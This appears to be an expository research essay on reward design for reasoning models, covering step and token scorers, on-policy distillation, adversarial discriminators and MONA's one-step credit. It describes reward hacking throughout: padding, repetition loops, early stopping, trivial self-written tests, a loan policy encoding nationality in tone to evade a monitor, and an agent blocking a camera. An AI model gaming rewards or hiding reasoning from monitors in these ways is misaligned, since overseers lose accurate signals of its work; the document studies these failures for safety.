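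$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1 - h(k)\big)$$

The policy's reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), which equals log S(t) − log S(t−1). If h is 0.1 at every step of a three-step solution, the solution has a 73% chance of being right and the reward for each step is −0.105. If h is instead 0.8 at the second step, the reward for that step is −1.61 and the chance of being right falls to 16%.

The rewards are differences of a potential, and Zhang and colleagues cite the shaping theorem in support. But the theorem shows only that shaping preserves the best policy for some original reward. Here the original reward is zero at every step, so there is no true outcome for the shaping to preserve. The potential of a finished answer is not zero, so the rewards add up to log S(K), the log of the scorer's score for an answer with K steps.

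Zhang and colleagues attribute CRM's stability to precise credit for each step. Their update gives each step all later rewards without discounting, so the credit for step $t$ is log S(K) − log S(t−1). The second term is again only a baseline, so apart from sampling noise and PPO's clipping, training would make the same average updates if the policy earned log S(K) once, at the end. CRM's stability therefore probably comes from the quality of the final verdict. An ablation supports this: when they took the logarithm of an ordinary step scorer's ratings, which gives rewards of the same form, answers quickly became very short and accuracy on 500 MATH problems ended at 71.4%, against 77.8% for CRM.

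The main results compare policies trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column is a plain average of the six benchmarks.

| Reward | MATH | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores, min-form (PURE) | 76.0 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 26.6 | 70.0 | 42.2 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| Outcome reward alone | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 16.6 | 30.0 | 62.5 | 43.7 |
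| CRM and outcome reward | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 72.5 | 49.7 |

CRM beat the outcome reward by almost five points on average, but most of that lead comes from the last three benchmarks, where the CRM policy solved eight more of the 100 total problems. On the three larger benchmarks, it led by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Adding the outcome reward to CRM lowered the score on AIME 2024 by three problems and raised it everywhere else, which gives an idea of the noise. These results suggest that CRM roughly matched outcome rewards in this experiment, which is still impressive for a policy that never had its answers checked.

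The evidence that CRM resists reward hacking comes from training curves in which its accuracy kept rising while the two step scorers that led to repetition failed. But those scorers' ratings were summed, so their failure was unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues used one starting model and report no repeat runs. The min-form also looked stable at first, so a stable stretch doesn't rule out later hacking.

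CRM has the same weakness. A lone "Thank you." contains no error, so $h$ should be close to 0 and the reward close to 0, the highest possible. Extra steps can only lower the total. The scorer's training pushes S down for complete wrong solutions, but a two-word reply isn't a typical wrong solution, so this training may not lower its S. If the policy ever produced this answer, the reward would favor it.

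CRM moves the outcome checks from the policy's training to the scorer's. Zhang and colleagues trained the scorer on Math-Shepherd, which marks whether each solution's final answer is correct and labels its steps. With all these labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% when choosing the best of 8 solutions to 56.6% when choosing the best of 128. When the researchers removed the labels for the first wrong step but kept those for the final answer, accuracy fell from 47.0% to 38.2% over the same range, as it does with more selection past the peak of an over-optimisation curve.

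### Tasks with no answer to check

None of these studies tested a task without checkable answers, such as writing an essay or giving advice. The 7,200 unanswered questions in the mixed runs by Cheng and colleagues were MATH problems whose answers the researchers withheld. Zhang and colleagues also trained their policy on mathematics. They tested CRM on biology, business, health, history and physics, but only by using it to choose among finished answers to exam questions, where it beat the other scorers by a few points at most.

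Such tasks have no outcome reward for the shaping theorem to preserve. A developer can still use the step scores as a potential and reward each step by the change in it, so that the total reward equals the scorer's score for the finished answer. Padding and splitting would then gain nothing unless they raised that final score. The policy could still learn to produce finished answers that the scorer overrates, which scoring only whole answers doesn't prevent either.

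Mixing in checkable questions may help less than the mathematics results suggest. Cheng and colleagues chose the questions with known answers at random from the same set as the others, so the policy could not tell which questions would receive an outcome reward. If the checkable questions are mathematics and the rest are essays, the policy can tell them apart. It could then learn to solve the mathematics honestly and exploit the scorer on the essays without lowering its outcome reward.

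A more promising design would draw the anchored questions at random from the task itself and have people judge those answers. A small share might be enough, as it was in the meta-evaluation experiments described earlier, although those had no step scores. Human judgments are a weaker anchor than an answer key, though, since people can also approve a fluent wrong answer. Even a perfect answer key can't detect when a policy reaches the right result by unsound reasoning.

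## Scorers that grade every token

A policy that writes its own step boundaries can split a step, merge several steps or stop after one. It cannot move token boundaries, because the tokenizer sets them. Grading every token therefore rules out the exploits in the previous sections that depend on moving boundaries. But an answer of several thousand tokens then needs several thousand scores, and a person cannot judge whether the word "the" deserves 0.6 or 0.7. Developers therefore derive token scores from labels for whole answers, or from the probabilities that another language model gives to each token.

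### A log ratio that adds up

PRIME, a training method that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, uses two extra language models. One is a frozen reference model. The other, the scorer, starts as a copy of it and then learns from outcomes. The reward for token $y_t$ after prefix $y_{<t}$ is

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

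where $\pi_\phi$ is the scorer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and β is 0.05. Suppose the pencil answer has reached "36 − 8 =". If the scorer gives "28" a probability of 90% and the reference gives it 60%, the token earns 0.05 × log 1.5, or about 0.02. If the scorer gives "26" 2% and the reference 20%, that token earns −0.115.

Probabilities multiply along an answer, so their logarithms add, and the token rewards sum to β times the log ratio for the whole answer. The scorer trains only on this sum, which a sigmoid turns into a probability that the answer is correct. Training fits that probability to the result of an answer-checking program. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this way to train a token scorer without step labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) derives the same sum for the steps of an agent, using preferences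 between whole runs.

Splitting a finished answer into smaller pieces therefore can't change its total score. Filler also doesn't automatically earn a reward, whereas it does when a step scorer gives every step something between 0 and 1. After any prefix, each model's next-token probabilities add up to 1, so the scorer can't raise every token's probability, and a token drawn from the reference model earns zero or less on average. But the policy isn't the reference model, and training can push it towards whichever tokens the scorer happens to have raised.

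### What the partial sums mean

The sum up to token $t$ is a score for a prefix, and Cui and colleagues give its exact meaning:

$$v(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t}\right]$$

This is a value score with the reference model as the completer. It averages the whole-answer scores $r(y)$ over all the ways the reference might finish, giving the best endings most of the weight. If right answers score 1 more than wrong ones, a prefix that the reference finishes correctly half the time is worth only 0.31 more than one that it finishes correctly once in a thousand tries. A blunder that takes the answer from the first case to the second would lose 0.31 when it happens, and the later tokens that settle the wrong answer would lose about 0.65.

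The formula limits how arbitrary a partial score can be. Training an ordinary reward model does not constrain the scores of prefixes, but with a log ratio the score of "28" follows from the scores of all its endings, so a bad prefix score requires bad scores for some complete answers. However, training covers few of those endings. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a mismatch between training, which fits the whole-answer ratio to the final label, and use, where the developer applies the scorer to prefixes.

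Partial sums affect credit even though they don't affect the total. Without discounting, a token's reward-to-go is the whole-answer score minus the partial sum before it. As in conditional reward modeling, the partial sum is only a baseline, so the average update is the same as if the scorer had read the answer once at the end. (Cui and colleagues cite the shaping theorem in support of PRIME, but the finished answer keeps its potential here, so the best policy can change.)

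One ablation separates the effects of the two parts. At 240 training steps, a plain policy-gradient method with outcome rewards averaged 36.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. Using the partial sums only as a baseline gave 36.6%, and using the full token rewards gave 37.8%. The full rewards add only the scorer's score for the whole answer, which suggests that this score helped more than the finer credit did. These are single runs with differences of about a point, so the evidence is weak.

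Length can still matter because PRIME's advantage formula subtracts a baseline, the other answers' average reward, from every token and then adds up what remains. If that average is −0.001 per token, a neutral filler token that scores 0 gets +0.001, and 500 of them add 0.5 to the credit of every token before them, which is half the reward for a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues had to drop a similar baseline because it penalized every step. PRIME's accuracy rose steadily over 800 rounds, so the effect must have been small in practice.

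### Retraining the scorer on fresh outcomes

PRIME retrains its scorer in every round because a fixed scorer becomes outdated as the policy changes. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions, and a program marks them right or wrong. After dropping questions that are too easy or too hard, the system computes the token rewards, trains the scorer on the new marks and updates the policy. The scorer needs no step labels, only the answers and marks that the policy's training already requires. Updating the scorer lengthens a round from 531 to 680 seconds.

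To test whether retraining matters, Cui and colleagues trained a scorer on 500,000 extra solutions, then froze it in one run and kept updating it in another. As the policy changed, they measured how well each scorer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The frozen scorer's accuracy started high and gradually fell. The updated scorer's accuracy improved, and the policy trained with it did better on the test problems. A third scorer, which began as a copy of the starting policy and learned only from the policy's own answers, did best. The researchers suspect that starting the scorer and the policy from the same model reduces the mismatch between them.

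The frozen scorer's decline occurred on complete answers, so it isn't specific to unfinished text. But retraining is a good defence against both kinds of exploit. If the policy learns to end every answer after a greeting, the next round's marks are all 0, and the scorer learns to score the end-of-text token low at that point. Retraining doesn't catch tricks that leave the answer correct, because filler in a correct solution gets a mark of 1 along with the rest, and the scorer may learn to favour it.

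With its default way of computing advantages, PRIME averaged 41.0% after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. With three other algorithms, the gain was between 1.7 and 3.6 points. All of these runs kept the outcome reward, so they don't show how a retrained token scorer would behave as the only reward.

### A teacher model as the grader

On-policy distillation replaces the trained scorer with a stronger language model, the teacher, and the policy takes the role of its student. The student writes an answer, and the reward for each token compares the two models' probabilities for it:

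$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

*MiniLLM* (2023) proposed training on the underlying objective, and *KDRL* (2025) points out that this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the log ratio as the reward.

Suppose that after "36 − 8 =" the teacher gives "28" a probability of 99% and "26" 1%, while the student gives them 80% and 20%. Writing "28" earns the student +0.21 and writing "26" earns −3.0, for an average of −0.43. If the student matches the teacher, both tokens earn exactly 0. If it always writes "28", it earns −0.01. The student's average reward at any prefix is minus its KL divergence from the teacher, so the average is never above zero and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The student therefore gets the highest average reward by matching the teacher at every prefix.

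*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, calls the objective "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behavior that is likely under the teacher model. The method also takes little compute. The post cites results from the developers of the Qwen models, who reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, compared with 67.6% with 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

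But a small student usually can't match a large teacher, and then it matters which prefixes it visits. Suppose an honest solution has 2,000 tokens to go, and the student's best imitation of the teacher still loses 0.05 per token, for a total of −100. If it starts to repeat a sentence instead, it might lose 7 at the start of the loop, because the teacher would do this only once in a thousand times. After a few repetitions, both models predict the next copy with near certainty, so each further token loses almost nothing. If each token is credited with the scores of all later tokens, the student would do much better by looping. Stopping early could raise the total for the same reason. This incentive isn't new in the sense used here, because the same total, given once for the finished answer, would favor the loop just as much.

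Most developers give each token only its own reward. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this token-only credit with full credit, where each token also gets credit for all later rewards, and with settings in between. In the worst case, the variance of the update grows with the fourth power of the answer's length under full credit and with the square under token-only credit. In a small artificial task, full credit also made the policy drift instead of moving steadily to its target.

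### Loops without credit for later tokens

Loops appear in practice even with token-only credit, so the incentive above can't fully explain them. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters against a teacher with 4 billion. Afterwards, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own answers, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive.

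When the untrained student's answers were ranked by the average token reward from the teacher, the top groups were longer and more repetitive, and almost none of their answers were correct. Averaging explains part of this. If 100 tokens of reasoning earn −0.1 each and 900 tokens of repetition earn −0.001 each, the repetition raises the average from −0.1 to −0.011 but slightly lowers the total. In a second pairing, the teacher came from the same starting model as the student. There the ranking favored short, correct answers, and training raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%.

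The teacher's grades are unreliable inside a loop because they depend on the prefix. In an experiment reported in *Mismatch Matters* (2026), a teacher took over from student answers that were already repetitive and continued the loop in 93% of cases. The scorer therefore gives the loop's tokens acceptable grades, and the reward does not push the student out. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) calls this state "spurious agreement" and adds a second cause. Training suppressed the student's usual token for ending an answer, while the teacher's ending token remained hard to learn. A method that updates only the tokens the student samples cannot reinforce a token the student never writes.

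These results undermine the "unhackable" label, at least for the average divergence per token. If a student loops in 38% of its answers and its teacher in 0.1%, that difference alone implies a divergence of at least 2 nats per answer. Averaged over 8,000 tokens, this is about 0.00025 nats per token, which would be invisible on a training curve.

Ordinary mistakes cause a milder version of the problem. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it. This assigns credit sensibly if the early penalty is large enough. But *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) finds that after a failed prefix, the teacher's probabilities split between continuing the mistake and correcting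 it. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a capable student trained only on problems it was getting wrong. Its divergence from the teacher fell during training, but so did its accuracy on new problems.

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some student models padded their answers up to the length limit, while others wrote an opening such as "We are given the problem" and stopped. In both cases the average token reward rose as accuracy dropped. They argue that padding dilutes a negative average and stopping preserves a good one. This explanation is only partly convincing, because each token in their update gets its own reward, so a filler token gets no credit for diluting the tokens before it. Dividing by more tokens can weaken the penalty for each mistake, but that doesn't by itself make filler more probable.

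### Fixes for distillation, and a reward with the wrong sign

Several simple changes help. Cui, Yan and colleagues ignored every answer that reached the length limit, and average accuracy on four competition benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still counted. Starting from a student first trained on worked examples gave 16.4%, though that student was also stronger to begin with. Wang and colleagues clip extreme token rewards or compress them logarithmically, and report that this eliminates the length problems.

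Fu and colleagues compare the teacher's and student's probabilities over the teacher's most likely next tokens, instead of only the token the student sampled. This raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 41.7%. But the old method reached 40.7% when it ignored special tokens that the two models treat differently, such as end-of-text markers, so those tokens caused much of its shortfall in that experiment.

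The choice of formula alone can also cause harm. The reward above comes from the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's tokens. A developer might instead use forward KL, which averages over the teacher's tokens, because it is also lowest when the models match. The token reward is then $-u \log u$, where $u$ is the teacher's probability divided by the student's. In the pencil example, the correct "28" gets a reward of −0.26 and the wrong "26" gets +0.15. The average reward over the student's tokens is still minus the forward KL, but an update that treats these rewards as fixed pushes the student towards the mistake.

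*OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard method leaves out the effect of the student's own parameters on the reward. Including it changes the forward KL reward to $u$, which is 1.24 for "28" and 0.05 for "26". For reverse KL, the correction is only a constant, so the standard method works without it. On a tool-use task where accuracy started at 24.6%, training with the uncorrected forward KL reward lowered it to 0%, and training with the corrected reward raised it to 59.0%.

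### Discriminators that train against the policy

SeqGAN, a method from 2016, introduced a different approach to grading unfinished text. It trains a discriminator to tell human writing from the policy's writing, and rewards the policy for text that the discriminator classifies as human. The discriminator reads only complete texts, so to score a token, SeqGAN has the current policy finish the text several times and averages the discriminator's scores. Math-Shepherd later labeled reasoning steps in much the same way, but it used a fixed model to write the completions and checked their final answers instead of using a discriminator. Because SeqGAN uses the current policy, its completions never come from an outdated model, but it needs several for every token.

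Recent versions mostly score whole answers instead of individual tokens. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the case where a developer can see a teacher's answers but not its probabilities. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, using the same pairwise loss as an ordinary reward model, and the student trains to raise the scores of its own answers. A perfect discriminator's score for an answer would be the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant. That log ratio is the total reward in on-policy distillation, so the discriminator would recover it from text alone, up to the constant.

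Updating the scorer during training addresses the main weakness of a fixed scorer, which is that the student can keep exploiting the same error. If the student finds a phrase that the discriminator overrates, it starts using the phrase often, and the next update trains the discriminator to score the phrase lower. PRIME also retrains its scorer, but it uses labels for whether each answer is correct. A discriminator is trained only on whether the student or the teacher wrote the answer, so it would not penalize a student for copying the teacher's mistakes.

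The drawback is that the discriminator keeps changing while the student trains on its scores. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends on which student answers the discriminator learns to reject. If these are only the latest ones, the discriminator can stop penalising an old trick, and the student can return to it. The paper proposes keeping older answers in the comparison, which makes the reward more stable. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) finds another problem in how the discriminator's scores are turned into advantages. When a student is close to its teacher, its answers to one question may get nearly the same score, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can then turn noise into a strong training signal. A changing scorer also makes over-optimisation harder to detect. With a fixed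 scorer, rising reward and falling accuracy reveal it, but if the scorer keeps getting stricter, the reward may stay flat while the policy gets better or worse.

### Token rewards learned from preferences, and what finer grain changes

The remaining way to get token rewards is to learn them from people's preferences between whole answers. The model scores each token, and training applies the pairwise loss to the sums of those scores. The preferences constrain only the sum, so the split among tokens is largely a guess. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a scorer as a baseline for a sentence-by-sentence scorer. On RewardBench, a test of whether a scorer prefers the better of two answers, the token scorer was right 76.4% of the time, a whole-answer scorer 78.0% and the sentence scorer 80.7%.

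Qiu and colleagues calculate a sentence's reward by subtracting the scorer's output at the start of the sentence from its output at the end. With equal weights, these differences add up to a single score for the whole answer, so they learn a weight for each sentence. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with each kind of reward and had another language model judge the replies to 805 prompts. The table shows how often the policy trained on sentence rewards won. The last column adjusts for the judge's preference for long replies.

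| Opponent's training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Whole-answer scorer, read once | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Whole-answer scorer, cut into sentences | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence scorer, read once | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Token scorer | 53.4% | 62.8% |

Two comparisons come close to isolating the effect of grain, because each keeps the scorer and changes only how often the policy gets a reward. The two rows for the whole-answer scorer show that using it to reward each sentence wiped out most of the benefit of training. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the scorer's errors on incomplete text, which fits the earlier finding that whole-answer training does not determine the scores of partial answers. With the sentence scorer, the policy rewarded for each sentence won 55.8% of the time against the policy rewarded once per reply, so finer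 rewards did slightly better. This scorer had learned to divide a reply's score among its sentences, so the finer grain itself probably did not cause the harm in the first comparison.

The token scorer's results suggest a different problem. Its policy was the closest competitor on raw wins but fell well behind after the adjustment, so it probably gained from writing long replies. This is expected when scores are summed over tokens, because small errors add up with length. An error of +0.001 per item adds 0.01 to the score of a ten-step answer but 8 to that of an 8,000-token answer, which is more than the weight of 5 that Gao and colleagues put on a correct answer.

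Scoring every token instead of every step therefore removes the exploits that depend on step boundaries, but by itself it worsens those that depend on length. It probably raises the overall risk, because a policy can change length more easily than step boundaries. A developer can offset this by making the token scores add up to a score for the whole answer, as PRIME's log ratios do before the baseline is subtracted, and by retraining the scorer on answers with known outcomes.

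## How far ahead credit should reach

A policy can also raise its total reward by writing something early that makes the scorer rate later steps higher. Whether training rewards this depends on the credit horizon, the number of later rewards that each step gets credit for. The best argument for scoring unfinished text begins with the fact that a developer can shorten the horizon only if each step has its own score.

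### A plan that pays off later

Suppose two answers have six steps each. In the honest answer, every step scores 0.8, for a total of 4.8. In the other, the opening scores only 0.5 but makes the scorer give the next five steps 1.0 each, for a total of 5.5. Such an opening might be "I have checked every line below with a calculator", though confident phrases barely affected most of the scorers in the earlier tests, so one that works would probably have to be subtler. The table shows how much credit each opening gets.

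| Later steps counted | Honest opening | Steering opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

If each step gets credit only for its own score, training favors the honest opening. Also counting the scores of two later steps is enough to reverse that. Discounting later rewards would keep training in favor of the honest opening, but only if each step counted for less than about 62% as much as the one before.

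This kind of reward hacking works only if the scorer reads earlier text when it rates a later step. A scorer that saw each step in isolation couldn't be hacked this way, but it also couldn't judge a step like "36 − 8 = 28" without knowing where the 36 came from.

Scoring the answer only once, at the end, doesn't help. The opening is still in the text and could raise the score from 0.8 to 1.0, and every step would share the credit because that score is the only reward. So by the test for newness, this is an old weakness of the scorer, and scoring each step offers a protection against it that a single final score can't.

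### One step of credit, plus foresight

People argued for supervising reasoning steps as a safety measure well before the current step scorers existed. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues that systems supervised this way are less likely to game a measure of the final result and can work on tasks where nobody can observe the result, such as long-range forecasts. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* adds that process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse.

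Scoring each step isn't enough to secure these benefits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that if each step still gets credit for all later rewards, the policy learns a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward, by whatever means. David Lindner, who worked on that paper, told podcast host Filan (2025) that "process supervision" now usually means rewarding individual steps and optimising the sum of those rewards. That setup rewards the policy for using early steps to steer later ones.

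MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of the whole reward-to-go, it credits step $i$ with

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for what the step achieves and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without looking at what the step actually led to. The change to the training code is small. It cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to the reward and runs the usual update.

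Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of which quantities influence which to prove how this changes the policy's incentives. A policy has an incentive to control something only if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is trained on. With full credit, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the current state and the two current rewards, so the theorem does not rule out an incentive to influence the approval itself.

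Steps are much longer here than in the earlier sections. A step ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so it is typically a whole turn, such as writing a set of tests.

### Three tasks with a hack built in

The researchers compared full credit and one-step credit on three tasks. On the two language tasks, the two versions had exactly the same rewards.

In the coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but was not asked whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps with full credit, the model would write the same easy test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that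 returned its input unchanged. Its training reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With one-step credit, the training reward was lower, but the programs were much better.

One-step credit doesn't explain all of this. Filan pointed out to Lindner that easy tests are also correct, so a rater that checked only correctness would give them full marks under either rule. Lindner thought the rater probably favored thorough tests somewhat, despite its instructions, and said that no run had rewarded correctness alone. One-step credit removed the reason to prefer easy tests, and the rater's preference may have added a reason to write thorough ones.

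In the loan task, the policy summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers generated the data so that the correct decision was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.4.

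With full credit, the policy earned a reward above 0.4 and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe an English applicant's finances in a more doubtful tone and to use that tone when deciding on the application. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the policy's reward fell sharply. With one-step credit, the policy earned about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

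Farquhar and colleagues conclude that anyone who trains against a monitor with full credit must accept the risk of encoded reasoning. The same risk applies when a step scorer penalises certain kinds of reasoning that an outcome reward encourages. But the penalty may not have caused the encoding in their experiment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty for mentioning nationality, so that mentioning it earned a reward, and the policy still left it out and encoded it in the tone. The model seems to have avoided the subject from the start.

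In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 4×4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one of the two boxes. If it blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both. Approval came from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended. The agent never blocked the camera at a horizon of one step, but did so more often as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without blocking.

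One-step training also made an agent that always blocked the camera unlearn the habit, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

All three tasks are small, and the researchers designed them to have a tempting hack. They also built a fourth, a series of auctions in which two agents could profit by agreeing on who would win. Even with full credit, the agents tried such deals and then went back to bidding honestly, so the task couldn't show whether one-step credit helps. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but didn't get them.

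### Approval that brings the outcome back

One-step credit protects the policy only if the approval doesn't carry later rewards back into the current step. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model decide from the summary and based the approval on whether its decision was correct. The policy quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality.

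Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval based on observed consequences, including the step labels that Math-Shepherd gets by sampling completions. In the six-step example, a value scorer that accurately forecast the total would give the steering opening 5.5 and the honest one 4.8, so even one-step credit would favor steering. The problem is smaller when a program checks a mathematical answer against a key. No opening can make the program accept 26, so a step that raises the success rate is usually a good step.

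Approval can also encourage reward hacking when an overseer foresees the high reward but not the bad way in which the policy will get it. Filan asked Lindner about an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which a model writes a book. The overseer reads the opening paragraph, correctly predicts that the book will sell, and approves, without realising that the book will turn into propaganda. Lindner agreed that this could happen, for instance if the approval came from a prediction market in which some traders foresaw the high reward, but thought it unlikely when a person judges whether a plan makes sense.

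In the only replication covered here, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the main contrast from the original researchers' released data, without a full retraining. Heath then replaced the exact approval with learned classifiers, which are closer to what a developer would have in practice.

| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 91.5% | 7.7% |
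| One-step credit, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| One-step credit, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because a policy that mostly fails at the task has little chance to hack it. Heath attributes the failure to too little training, which is plausible because the run lasted 1,536 steps and the original runs lasted about a million. The learned approval also had an advantage that a real overseer may lack, because it included a classifier for predicting the hack. MONA is meant to work even when nobody has recognised the hack.

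### Useful steps that look useless

The scores 0.5, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 could also belong to a clever solution. Its opening might be an odd substitution that looks pointless but makes everything after it easy. One-step credit rejects both this opening and the steering one because the only evidence in favor of either comes later.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move turned out to be brilliant, but a policy trained with MONA would probably never learn one like it, because it looked like a blunder to top players and an overseer wouldn't have approved of it. The policy can still surpass its overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is an expert's own value function, a perfectly optimised policy does at least as well as the expert, and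 it can do better by choosing the best-rated action every time. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing hacks as they appear works well enough.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, an essay by Steven Byrnes that predates the MONA paper, argues that the drawback is much larger. Suppose an AI system that is designing an aircraft proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. To reward this properly, the overseer has to recognise it as the one proposal among perhaps a million similarly reasonable ones that moves the project forward, which may require knowing almost as much about the project as the system does. Byrnes expects the problem to be worst for information-gathering steps, because their value depends on what the system doesn't yet know, which the overseer can't see.

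This is a serious problem for long projects. It is a smaller one for mathematical answers of a few dozen lines, where the scorer has the whole prefix and no relevant information lies outside it. Even for these answers, a scorer trained on ordinary solutions will tend to underrate unusual ones.

Filan is more optimistic about Go. Commentators found Move 37 surprising but didn't dismiss it, so a panel of strong players might have approved of it after some thought. Filan suggested training a Go program with a good amateur's judgment as the approval and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. That would directly measure how much performance is lost by limiting credit. The three MONA tasks can't measure this, because the extra reward from full credit came from hacking.

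Training can also use a middle setting, with credit for the next few steps and approval for later ones. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally brought better performance and more hacking. But the relationship isn't always smooth. In a small decision problem constructed by Farquhar and colleagues, looking one step ahead earns the maximum return of 91, while looking two steps ahead earns −91.

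### What one-step credit leaves open

Under one-step credit, a step can still fool the scorer directly, so a fluent wrong step that scores 0.9 earns 0.9. In the coding task, policies sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected output, which takes only one step. The researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. Byrnes expects steps to look better than they are and their explanations to become gradually more manipulative, but considers this much less dangerous than rewarding a system for gaining influence in the real world.

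A short horizon can make early stopping worse. If "Thank you." scores 0.9 and an honest opening scores 0.8, one-step credit favors "Thank you.", while adding up the step scores would have favored the honest answer, which totals 4.8. Filler can also still earn credit for itself, as it does under Delta's update in the section on adding up step scores.

The policy can also get around the short horizon if it controls where steps end. The policies that learned to merge a whole solution into one step did so for other reasons, but under one-step credit a merged step would contain both the steering sentence and the text that benefits from it. The environment set the step boundaries in the MONA tasks, but the developer would have to set them for a chain of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately.

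### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The alternative is to ignore the steps and reward only the final answer, but this can reward unsound reasoning that reaches the correct answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards and had four annotators check 403 solutions that reached the correct answer. The annotators judged 152 of them, or 38%, to be unsound.

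The problems varied a lot in this respect. These figures combine the outcome-trained model with a second model, described below.

| Problems | Correct solutions checked | Judged unsound |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

"Unsound" covers a wide range of faults. The most common was skipping a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, which a lenient teacher might let pass. Others were unproven assumptions, patterns inferred from a few cases, errors that didn't affect the result, and lucky coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In the "Miracle Steps" of the title, the solution goes wrong or stalls, and then the correct result appears with no derivation. Miracle Steps made up 21 of the 131 faults the researchers classified.

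The model may have memorized some of the answers. The researchers had it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 83% of problems with a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of problems with other faults. An outcome reward reinforces a memorized answer as strongly as a derived one.

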